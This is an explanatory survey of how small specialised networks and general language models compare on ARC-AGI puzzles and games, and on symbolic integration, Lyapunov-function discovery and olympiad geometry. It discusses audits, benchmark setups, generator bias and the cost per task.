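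Real tasks are larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours and a median of three demonstrations per task (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The solver gets two attempts at each test grid. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects and simple counting.

ARC-AGI-1 is the original 2019 puzzle set. Two people who took its private tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but has more complex rules. Each of its tasks was solved by at least two untrained members of the public, but AI systems score much lower on it than on ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores usually fall by a factor of 2.5 to 3 between versions, but for the systems in this section the factor ranges from 1.7 to 16.

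ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. At each step the player sees a 64 by 64 grid and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people need the first time they play (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

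Scores also depend on which set of tasks a system was tested on. Anyone can download the public evaluation tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, does not publish the semi-private tasks, but it sends them to AI companies' models for testing, so they could leak. Only the final scoring of the yearly contest uses the private tasks. During the contest, entries compete on the semi-private tasks in a ranking confusingly called the public leaderboard.

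### The scores of October 2025

Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on the Tiny Recursive Model set its scores beside those of general models:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | 44.6% | 7.8% | public |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 37.0% | 4.9% | semi-private |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 66.7% | 16.0% | semi-private |

So the Tiny Recursive Model was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro but already well behind another leading general model. Even its lead over Gemini is uncertain, because the two models faced different tasks, and the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tested the older Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found that it scored 41% on the public tasks and 32% on the semi-private ones. That 9-point drop is larger than the Tiny Recursive Model's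 lead over Gemini. ARC Prize did match the difficulty of the sets in ARC-AGI-2, but the lead there is about nine tasks solved out of 120 against about six.

The fall in the older network's score was on the high side of normal variation, and ARC Prize did not regard it as a sign of cheating. A network that had memorised the public tasks would have dropped to perhaps 10%. On ARC-AGI-2 the older network scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not count as meaningful progress.

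### Where the small networks learn the rule

ARC Prize then changed one part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model at a time to see what produced the score. The hierarchy contributed little, as in Sudoku. An ordinary transformer of the same size, used in its place without any tuning, scored within about 5 points of the original model. The outer loop, which feeds the network's answer back in to be revised, contributed far more. Allowing one revision instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it.

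Most of that benefit comes from running the loop during training, which improves the network's first guess. A network trained with 16 passes but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one pass.

More surprisingly, the network doesn't see the demonstrations when it answers a puzzle. It gets only one input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle and any rotation or recolouring applied to it. Suppose the falling-cells task has the label 17. In training, the network receives the first demonstration's input with label 17 and has to produce that demonstration's output. It does the same for the second demonstration and for hundreds of altered copies. Each kind of alteration has its own label, since it can change the rule. If the grid is turned on its side, for example, the cells fall sideways. Gradually the numbers attached to label 17 come to stand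 for something like "cells fall". In the test, the network receives the new grid with label 17 and applies what the label stands for.

The network learns each rule by training on that puzzle's demonstrations, and it cannot attempt a puzzle whose label it has not trained on. The test outputs never appear in training, so no answers are leaked. Learning from other puzzles contributes less. When ARC Prize removed 560 additional tasks and trained only on the 400 evaluation tasks, the score fell from 41% to 31%.

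CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is the extreme case, with only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random parameters and trains on that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of its grids. "Cells fall" is a shorter description than a list of every output cell, so a network that finds the rule can compress the grids better than one that memorises them. Training takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card, and Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize suspects that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model would do about as well if it had to train on each puzzle separately, but did not run that experiment.

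### The audit of the Tiny Recursive Model

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested the copy of the newer network that ARC Prize had used to verify its performance. They ran it on the 400 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and counted only its first answer to each, although the contest allows two.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, majority vote | 40.00% |
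| One pass on the original puzzle | 29.25% |
| 1,000 copies, identifier blank | 0% |
| 1,000 copies, random identifier | 0% |

To vote, the network answers 1,000 rotated, recoloured or shifted versions of the test grid. A program then reverses each change and selects the most frequent answer. This use of inference compute, a kind described in the first section, accounts for over a quarter of the score. ARC Prize had found that the older network's score fell only slightly with fewer votes, so the first few dozen may provide most of the gain. Even in a single pass, the network scores 29.25%, which is remarkable for 7 million parameters.

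The zeros follow from the design, because the identifier is the network's only link to the demonstrations. Blanking it is like giving a person the test grid without the examples, so that they could not know that the cells should fall. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works as a key to a small stored program, which the rest of the network runs as a shared interpreter. They did not look inside the network to check this, but it is consistent with both audits.

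They also decoded the network's answer after each step of its recursion. With the full voting procedure, it scored 38.25% after the first step, which is 94% of its final accuracy, and 40.38% after the second. Further steps made almost no difference, even beyond the number used in training. In Sudoku, by contrast, Glass and colleagues' looping network kept improving up to 64 steps, probably because the solver must carry each deduction to other cells, whereas many ARC rules are easy to apply once known. The difficult part of ARC is finding the rule, which these networks do during training.

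Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition. The network finds a rule from two or three examples and applies it to a grid it has never seen, so it is not just looking up answers. But the audits give little support to the popular idea that it thinks through an unfamiliar puzzle step by step. They also show that the comparison with general models is uneven, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had to infer each rule from demonstrations in its prompt without updating its parameters, while the small network could train for hours on the same demonstrations.

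### Test-time training and the 2025 contest

Test-time training means adjusting a model's parameters on the demonstrations of the problem it is about to answer. The small networks start this training from random values, but it can also start from a model already trained on such puzzles. For the falling-cells task, a program would make rotated and recoloured copies of the two demonstrations and briefly fine-tune the model to turn each input into its output. The model would then answer the test grid with its adjusted parameters.

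A team called NVARC won ARC Prize 2025 with this method. Its language model of 4 billion parameters scored 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of about $0.20 per task. The runner-up, the ARChitects, scored 16.53%. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), by another team, entrants get four L4 graphics cards for 12 hours to do 240 tasks, which is equivalent to 12 minutes on one card per task. Entries must also run offline, so they cannot call a commercial model.

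NVARC did the computationally demanding work before the contest. NVIDIA says the team broke puzzles down into concepts and used increasingly strong open models to generate new puzzles in stages. The small model then trained on this large and varied set of synthetic puzzles. During the contest, it only had to recognise a pattern and adapt to it, using test-time training to learn the details of each puzzle. According to ARC Prize (2025), the final system combined an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 model with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

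The 4-billion-parameter model is small compared with Gemini or Grok, but it has about 570 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model. It also depended on larger models for its training puzzles. Programs can generate synthetic puzzles without that help. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes a model of about 200 million parameters trained on 2.3 million tasks, which were made by programs that used symmetries, paths through grids and cellular automata. Larger models seem to add variety in the rules, which is hard to program by hand when every test puzzle follows a new rule.

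General models were already ahead when ARC Prize announced the result in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on the semi-private tasks at $2.20 per task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31% at $0.81 per task. The start-up Poetiq raised Gemini's score to 54%, at about $31 per task, by putting the model in a program that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. Later that month, Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

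These models had probably been trained on similar puzzles too. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the benchmark's standard colours for those digits, but the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but could not tell how much this had raised the score or whether Google had intended it. The contrast between small models trained on the task and general models new to it was therefore already weaker than it looked.

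### From 24% to 91% in a year

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a 2026 target of 85% on the private tasks, within the contest's limits on computing. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, according to results the foundation released on December 4 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The previous year's winning score was 24.03%.

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes how Chen's system works, so the winning score alone is not evidence for large models or small ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the semi-private tasks used for the public leaderboard. That system is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open general model with 176 billion parameters, 44 times as many as NVARC's.

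A model of that size does not normally fit on the contest's hardware. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 352 gigabytes, and four L4 cards have 96 gigabytes in total. The system discards some of the model's sub-networks and stores the parameters of the others in three bits each. At three bits, even all 176 billion parameters would take up only 66 gigabytes. Storing parameters at such low precision degrades a model, so the compressed copy also goes through distillation. A separate small model predicts the next few tokens for the large one to check, which speeds up text generation.

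The system runs several copies of the model separately as programming agents. Each writes a program to transform the input grids into the output grids and tests it. Another agent, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

An agent that writes programs can partly check them against the demonstrations. In the falling-cells task, a program that turns the grid upside down passes the first demonstration but fails the second, so the agent can reject it and try another. A program that passes both may still be wrong on the test grid, but the check rules out many bad guesses without access to the answer. Legal-move checks and chess engines provide the same advantage in chess. To benefit from it, a model must be able to write a program for an unfamiliar rule, and broad training on text and code is a plausible source of that ability.

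Frieder's system had 176 billion parameters against 4 billion, but it also used a newer model and a different method, so its better result can't be attributed to size alone. One of the two submissions selected for final scoring on ARC-AGI-2 also used parameters from further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The paper's title reflects its conclusion that no single component explains the result. Measuring the effect of size would require running the same agents with a much smaller model from the same family.

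The comparison rules out the explanation that general models win only because they use more compute on each puzzle. NVARC and Frieder both had four L4 cards for 12 hours. Frieder's heavily compressed general model, which wrote programs, scored 87%, while NVARC's small specialised model with test-time training scored 24%, although only NVARC's was tested on the private tasks.

Small models improved in 2026 too. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. This is more than the 31% Gemini 3 Pro scored on the semi-private tasks a year earlier, and close to Claude Opus 4.5's 37.6%.

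### How the setup changes scores on ARC-AGI-3

On the game-based third version of ARC-AGI, the best verified score by a general model was 0.51% at launch in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard setup and 99.9% with another.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. A game takes many moves, and the model receives a new request for each one. In the standard setup it carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The second setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it becomes too long. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

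| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Forgetting can lower a player's score because every wasted action counts against it. Suppose a player discovers on the fifth move that touching a red block ends the level. If the notes leave this out, the player may have to discover it again. Each wasted action also requires another request to the model, which explains why the weaker results in the table cost more. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored about the same at every level of effort shown.

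OpenAI had found the same problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with two settings turned on, one that retains reasoning and one that condenses the conversation. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on.

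Other teams made larger changes. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a system in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games with the standard setup and 95.35% with Schema. Schema replayed any game on which it scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. This raised its result, but second attempts at some games could hardly account for a gain of 82 points. NVIDIA (2026) likewise raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system, AVO.

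None of these changes altered the models' parameters, so a poor score on ARC-AGI-3 can mean either that the model lacked an ability or that it had no way to use it. A comparison between a small model and a general one has to determine which. The standard setup is a sensible way to compare companies' models on equal terms. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in that setup with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. With the provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, which is the better guide to what the model can do.

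The model matters as well as the setup. Between July and September, the best verified score under the standard setup rose from 7.78% to 62.7%, and that gain came with a new model.

Frieder's compressed model shows how much a smaller system can gain from the right software around it. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, using one graphics card for nine hours. Its agents try short batches of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain when a conversation grows too long for the model. The model does not train on the test games, so it keeps everything it learns about a game in the current conversation and those files. Its score is higher than Astra's 62.7%, but Astra had only its notes, so the higher score does not mean the compressed model is the better player.

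### Very cheap systems, and cost per task as a measure

While the top scores rose, several people tried to find out how little computing the puzzles require. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model scored 44% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the same as the Tiny Recursive Model, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The whole run cost 67 cents, or about 0.17 cents for each of the 400 tasks.

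Vakde's model is an ordinary transformer, but like the looping networks it trains on the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle. An earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had 28 million parameters and no special architecture. It scored 27.5% for $2, which by Vakde's estimate is 1/333 of the cost of training the Tiny Recursive Model. These results support ARC Prize's audit, since a network with no recursive loop can match the looping ones if it trains on the same demonstrations.

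AlexNot has no neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe it as a search for the program that best compresses a puzzle's grids. It varies a population of candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the same early-childhood concepts as the benchmark, guide the search. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (13.33%), with 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor.

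AlexNot also solves some puzzles that neural networks miss. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24.03%, but that was on the private tasks, so the difference does not precisely measure what AlexNot added.

A parameter count is not much use for comparing AlexNot with Gemini, but cost per task at least applies to both. It also includes repeated attempts, voting and long reasoning, which a parameter count leaves out. For this reason, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost. The last column below shows the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

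| System | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | public | $0.000035 | $0.0003 |
| NVARC | 24.03% | private | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | semi-private | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | semi-private | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | semi-private | $15.72 | $29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's program | 54% | semi-private | $31 | $57 |
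| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 2% | semi-private | $1.68 | $84 |

The bottom row shows that parameter count is a poor guide to cost. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has only 27 million parameters, but it cost twice as much per task as Gemini 3 Pro because ARC Prize had to train it on the test puzzles before it could answer them.

These costs are also hard to compare because they cover different things. The $1.68 includes nearly all the small network's training. Gemini's $0.81 is what a customer pays, and includes only whatever share of Google's development costs is built into the price. NVARC's $0.20 leaves out the larger models that wrote its training puzzles, and AlexNot's figure leaves out the time two people spent thinking about pattern detectors. Cost per task measures what it takes to answer the next puzzle once somebody has built the system. That may be enough for someone choosing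 a system to use, but it is much less useful for judging whether progress required scale.

Prices also fall quickly, so a small model whose only advantage is price can lose it within months. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $4,500 per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, a 390-fold reduction.

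Cost per solved task also treats all puzzles as equal. AlexNot is thousands of times better value than anything else in that column, but it leaves 104 of the 120 puzzles unsolved, and its price doesn't show what solving them would cost. Raising Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% took 38 times as much money per task, so the later puzzles are much more expensive than the earlier ones. It is fairer to fix the budget and count how many puzzles each system solves, as the ARC Prize contest does. A small specialised model had the best result on that basis in 2025, but by the end of 2026 the 76-million-parameter model, at 35.69%, was more than 50 points behind Frieder's compressed general model on the same leaderboard.

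## Lyapunov functions and integrals: making problems from their solutions

The Sudoku and ARC networks learned from puzzles that came with answers. Many problems in mathematics have few known answers to learn from, because nobody has a reliable method of finding them. Backward generation gets around this by having a program choose a solution first and then build a problem to fit it. François Charton and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, used this method to train small transformers that outscored established software, in 2019 on integrals and in 2024 on Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system is stable. But the program also determines which problems the model trains on, and later tests have shown that the model's performance depends heavily on that selection.

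### Integrals made from derivatives

Differentiating a function means working out how fast it changes, and a program can do this by applying a few fixed rules. Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f, which is much harder. A full description of the Risch algorithm, the basis of modern methods, takes more than 100 pages. Many functions, such as e^(x²), have no integral that can be written using the usual functions.

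Differentiating a function is easier than integrating one, so Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, made integration problems by differentiating functions. If the program picks x² sin x, for example, it stores the derivative, 2x sin x + x² cos x, as the problem and x² sin x as the answer. The model learns to turn one string of symbols into the other, much as it would learn to translate a sentence. Anyone can check an answer by differentiating it.

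Lample and Charton made 40 million examples this way, but the method rarely produces a short problem with a long answer. The integral of x³ sin x, for example, has four terms, and a program that picks answers at random will almost never pick that sum. So they added 20 million examples from integration by parts, which derives new integrals from old ones. If the program has stored −cos x as the integral of sin x, it can work out that x cos x integrates to x sin x + cos x. Another 20 million came from forward generation, where the program writes a random function and uses SymPy, a free algebra package, to integrate it. Forward generation can supply only problems that existing software can solve.

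The model was a transformer with six layers and an internal width of 512, or roughly 44 million parameters if the rest of its layout was standard. Larger models did no better. The model used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and produces a ranked list of complete ones. On 500 backward-generated integrals, its first answer was right 98.4% of the time, and at least one of its top 50 was right 99.6% of the time. Mathematica, with 30 seconds per problem, solved 84.0%, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%.

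### Problems that the generator left out

Within weeks, Ernest Davis (2019) objected in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* that the test favoured the model. Every problem in the comparison was the derivative of a randomly chosen function, and derivatives tend to be far longer than the functions they come from. In the backward data, problems averaged 70 symbols and answers 21. By Davis's account, the model beat Mathematica on enormously complicated functions that happen to have much simpler integrals, a class Mathematica's developers had little reason to care about.

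Davis also gave examples of what the generator could hardly ever produce. The function sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) looks complicated but always equals 1, so its integral is x. Charton told him that the system did no simplification at that stage and would not have solved such problems. It also lacked special functions, such as Bessel functions, which Mathematica can use in its answers.

A later result suggests that Mathematica's 84% was unusually low. In *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021), a combination of eight trained models scored 99.79% and Mathematica scored 98.30%, which reduced the trained models' lead from 15 points to 1.5. Mathematica's higher score must come from the choice of problems, the time limit or the version of the program.

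Lample and Charton's own paper contains the clearest evidence of bias from the generator. They trained models on different mixtures of data and tested each one on forward and backward problems, allowing 50 answers:

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 96.2% | 17.2% |
| Backward only | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| Backward and integration by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% |
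| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% |

The model trained only on backward data had learned that integrating makes an expression shorter, so it failed on functions like x⁵ sin x, whose integrals are longer. Training on a mix of data from the generators fixed this on these test sets.

But it did not teach the model the rules of calculus. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the version trained on all three kinds of data on problems close to ones it could solve. It integrated 26x⁴² correctly but got 88x⁴² wrong. Across many coefficients between 1 and 100, its first answer to problems of this form was wrong 45.5% of the time, though the top 50 always included a correct one. The model did worse on sums of two powers of x that it could integrate separately, even though the integral of the sum is just the sum of the two answers. It got its first answer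 wrong 84.9% of the time and all of its top 50 wrong 70.8% of the time.

Some of those powers were as high as 1,000, whereas 99.4% of the positive integers in a sample of the training data were between 1 and 100, so unfamiliar numbers may explain part of the failure. But even with familiar numbers, the model's first answer was wrong for 29.2% of sums of two simple functions. The failure rate also rose with length, from 1.6% on expressions with up to 15 operations, the range used in training, to 59.2% on expressions with 35. A random test set drawn from the same generator as the training data contains few such cases, so a model can score near 100% on it and still fail on school-level sums.

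Despite this bias, Lample and Charton found that the model trained only on SymPy's integrals could sometimes integrate functions that SymPy could not. In *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), Charton used experiments on matrices to argue that a model trained on solvable cases might also work on hard ones. Lyapunov functions were a harder test of that idea because no general method exists for finding them.

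### What a Lyapunov function proves

A dynamical system is a set of equations x′ = f(x), where x lists the current values of some quantities and x′ their rates of change. For a pendulum, the quantities are its angle and its speed. Suppose f(0) = 0, so the system can rest at 0. It is stable there if it stays close to 0 whenever it starts close enough.

A pendulum with friction is stable because it keeps losing energy. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that any function V that behaves like energy will do as a proof:

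V(0) = 0,
V(x) > 0 everywhere else,
∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0.

Here ∇V, the gradient, lists the slopes of V in each direction, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. V is like the height of a bowl whose lowest point is at 0, and the third condition means that the system never climbs the sides. For a global Lyapunov function, which covers every starting point, V must also grow without limit far from 0.

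Checking a proposed V is often a matter of algebra. Take the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, for which no polynomial V exists. A model in the 2024 study proposed V = ln(1 + 5x²) + y². Multiplying the slopes of V by the rates of change gives

∇V · f = −[5x² + 5x²y² + 5(x − xy)² + 2y²] / (1 + 5x²).

Everything in the square brackets is a square with a positive factor, so V never increases and the system is stable.

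Finding V is much harder. Theorems guarantee that one exists for large classes of stable systems, but they give no way to construct it. Sum-of-squares solvers, such as SOSTOOLS, look for a polynomial V that they can write as a sum of squares, like the expression in the brackets. They work on small polynomial systems, but the time and memory they need grow very quickly with the size of the system.

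### Building a system around its Lyapunov function

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) generated V first. Suppose the program picks V = x² + 2y², whose gradient is (2x, 4y). It then needs an f for which ∇V · f is never positive.

1. The obvious choice is the negative gradient, f = (−2x, −4y). Here the system rolls straight downhill. But a model could then recover V by integrating f, which is an easier problem than the one it is supposed to learn.
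2. The program multiplies each part by the square of a random function. With 1 and x as the random functions, f becomes (−2x, −4x²y). Squares are never negative, so the system still never climbs.
3. It adds a movement along the side of the bowl, at right angles to the gradient, which leaves V unchanged. The vector (4y, −2x) points that way. Multiplied by a random function, say y, it gives (4y², −2xy).

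The finished problem is

x′ = −2x + 4y²
y′ = −4x²y − 2xy,

and the answer is V = x² + 2y². To check it, compute 2x(−2x + 4y²) + 4y(−4x²y − 2xy). The two terms in xy² cancel and leave −4x² − 16x²y², which is never positive. Every system with this V has the form "downhill plus sideways", so in principle the method can reach all of them.

A problem generated from its solution can give away the answer. Charton (2024), in *Discovering global Lyapunov functions*, compares this with finding the roots of a polynomial. A model can read the roots directly from (x − 2)(x − 5)(x − 7), but has to calculate them if it is given x³ − 14x² + 59x − 70. In the Lyapunov problem, using vectors of length 1 perpendicular to ∇V would leave the length of ∇V in the equations as a clue. The program therefore uses vectors of other lengths, then expands and simplifies the result. Charton concedes that this doesn't guarantee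 that every clue is removed.

Alfarano and colleagues made a million polynomial systems with two to five equations, and a million others with functions such as cosines and exponentials. The polynomial set took 210 hours of processor time, under a second per system. A sum-of-squares solver, working forwards from random systems, needed about two minutes for each example it contributed. (AlphaGeometry's synthetic proofs, in the next section, are another case of training data that a program makes without human solutions.)

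The model was again a transformer, with eight layers in each half and a width of 640, which gives roughly 90 million parameters by the same estimate as before. Training took 12 to 15 hours on eight GPUs.

### The results, and 300 examples from a solver

On new polynomial systems from its own generator, the model's first answer was right 99% of the time, but given the results with integrals, that score means little. A more informative test used systems from the solver, which were made in a way the model had never seen. It scored 73% on these when allowed 50 answers, whereas a model that had only learned to undo its own generator would have scored close to zero. The score on the corresponding test for integrals was 27.5%, so the more careful generator seems to have helped.

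Alfarano and colleagues then added 300 solver-made examples to the million training examples. These were barrier functions, which satisfy weaker conditions than Lyapunov functions and may equal zero away from the origin. The model's score rose from 73% to 83% on the solver's Lyapunov problems and from 35% to 89% on its barrier problems. Adding 3,000 examples instead of 300 raised the scores by only a few more points.

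Alfarano and colleagues gave 25 first-year master's students in mathematics three systems each and half an hour to solve them. The students solved 7 of 75. The model solved 84% of the full set of 1,500 such systems when it was allowed 50 answers per system and a program picked out the right one. SOSTOOLS could solve every system in the set, so the model outperformed the students but not the existing software. The researchers did not test any general model.

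The hardest test used random systems, without selecting for solvable ones. Most are probably unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so even a perfect method would score well below 100%.

| Method | Polynomial, 2–3 equations | Polynomial, 2–5 equations | Non-polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| findlyap, a sum-of-squares solver | 1.1% | 0.7% | cannot attempt |
| LyzNet, the best neural rival | 4.3% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
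| Transformer, 300,000 solver-made examples | 11.7% | 8.0% | not tested |
| Transformer, 1 million backward and 300 solver-made | 11.8% | 10.1% | not tested |
| Transformer, 2 million backward and 300 solver-made | 11.2% | 9.9% | 12.7% |

LyzNet's scores understate its ability because it was designed for a different task, finding stability near the origin. In the third row, a transformer trained only on the solver's barrier functions did just as well on the smallest systems, which weakens the case for backward generation. A version of the model about half the size, trained on backward data alone, solved only 2.3% and 1.6% of the polynomial systems. When one training example in a thousand was a solver-made barrier function, it solved 9.2% and 6.4%. Most of the success on random systems therefore depended on a small amount of forward data.

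Backward generation took much less processor time. The solver needed 9,670 hours to make 300,000 examples, while a million backward examples and 300 from the solver took about 220 hours in total. Backward generation could also supply larger systems and non-polynomial ones, which the solver could not.

Model size may also have mattered. On systems of up to five equations, the half-sized model scored 6.4% and the full model 10.1%, although the smaller one was trained on more solver-made examples. Without added examples, the two scored almost the same on the solver's own problems, at 70% and 73%. Alfarano and colleagues expect larger models to help with larger systems.

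They also trained the model on its own verified answers. Adding 1,000 of these for random systems raised its scores on new random systems from 11.7% to 13.5% and from 9.6% to 11.9%. In his talk, Charton cautioned that although the group could solve random problems, "We don't know yet how to solve interesting problems".

### Published systems and general models

Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, compared the 2024 transformer with other methods on 600 systems made by its own recipe and 109 published in the control literature. The task was easier because V only had to work within a bounded region. Each method had five minutes per system.

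In Fu and colleagues' own method, a language model proposes which terms V should contain, such as x², xy and y², and an ordinary optimisation program then finds each term's coefficient. The language model is Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 30,000 solved systems, and on 820 more where the model had failed but a local search had found the terms. All the training took 7.4 hours on one gaming graphics card.

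| Method | Generated systems solved (of 600) | Published systems solved (of 109) |
|---|---|---|
| SOSTOOLS | 174 | 68 |
| 2024 transformer, writing all of V | 141 | 41 |
| 2024 transformer, numbers refitted | 263 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-2B without fine-tuning, writing all of V | 64 | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-2B without fine-tuning, terms only | 126 | 78 |
| SLyM | 326 | 92 |

The 2024 transformer solved more than twice as many generated systems as the untuned Qwen. Qwen did better on systems that people had chosen, and its lead was clear when the optimiser supplied the numbers, even though only the transformer had been trained for the task, on a million examples. This would be expected if the transformer's skill was partly specific to the kind of problem its generator produces. But Qwen may have seen some of the published systems in its general training, which would inflate its score.

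Fine-tuning shows the same pattern. The first round of fine-tuning raised Qwen's score from 126 to 297 on generated systems, but only from 78 to 85 on published ones.

Splitting the problem helped every model and roughly doubled the scores on generated systems. The 2024 transformer had often found a suitable form for V but put the wrong numbers in it. Refitting those numbers solved 122 more systems without changing any of the model's parameters, another case where the problem formulation mattered as much as the model.

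In the new test, SOSTOOLS solved 174 of the 400 generated polynomial systems, findlyap, the team's own Python counterpart to SOSTOOLS, solved 92, and the 2024 transformer, writing all of V, solved 81. In 2024 the transformer had solved ten times as many systems as findlyap. Part of that lead therefore came from comparing the transformer with a weak solver. The rest may come from the task, since sum-of-squares methods work better on a bounded region than on the whole space.

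General models have since proved open problems (see the section on formal proof), so they might do well here too. In Cao, Song and colleagues' *LLM2Cert* (2026), a program driven by a language model had to prove stability or safety for 105 systems, most of them taken or adapted from the literature. About 60% of single proposals passed the checks, rising to 77% when the model could respond to the checker's feedback. *BarrierBench* (2025) gives language models a similar task on 100 systems, which is to find a V that proves the system never enters an unsafe region. Both papers use their own collections of systems, so neither tests a current general model on the random systems of 2024, where the small transformer's lead was widest.

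## Olympiad geometry: a small language model joined to a deduction engine

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, uses its neural network for much less of the task than Charton's transformers, which wrote out whole answers for another program to check. A conventional program does all the deduction, and when it gets stuck, a language model with 151 million parameters suggests a point to add to the diagram. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, while GPT-4 solved none. Much of this advantage over the larger model came from the deduction program rather than the small language model. In 2025, a faster program of the same kind also solved 25 with points chosen at random.

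### How the two parts take turns

AlphaGeometry reads problems in a formal language that lists points and the relations between them, such as equal distances, right angles or four points on one circle. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC. In the formal language, the equal sides become `a b = a c`. The goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal, which becomes `eqangle b a b c c b c a`. This means that the angle between the lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

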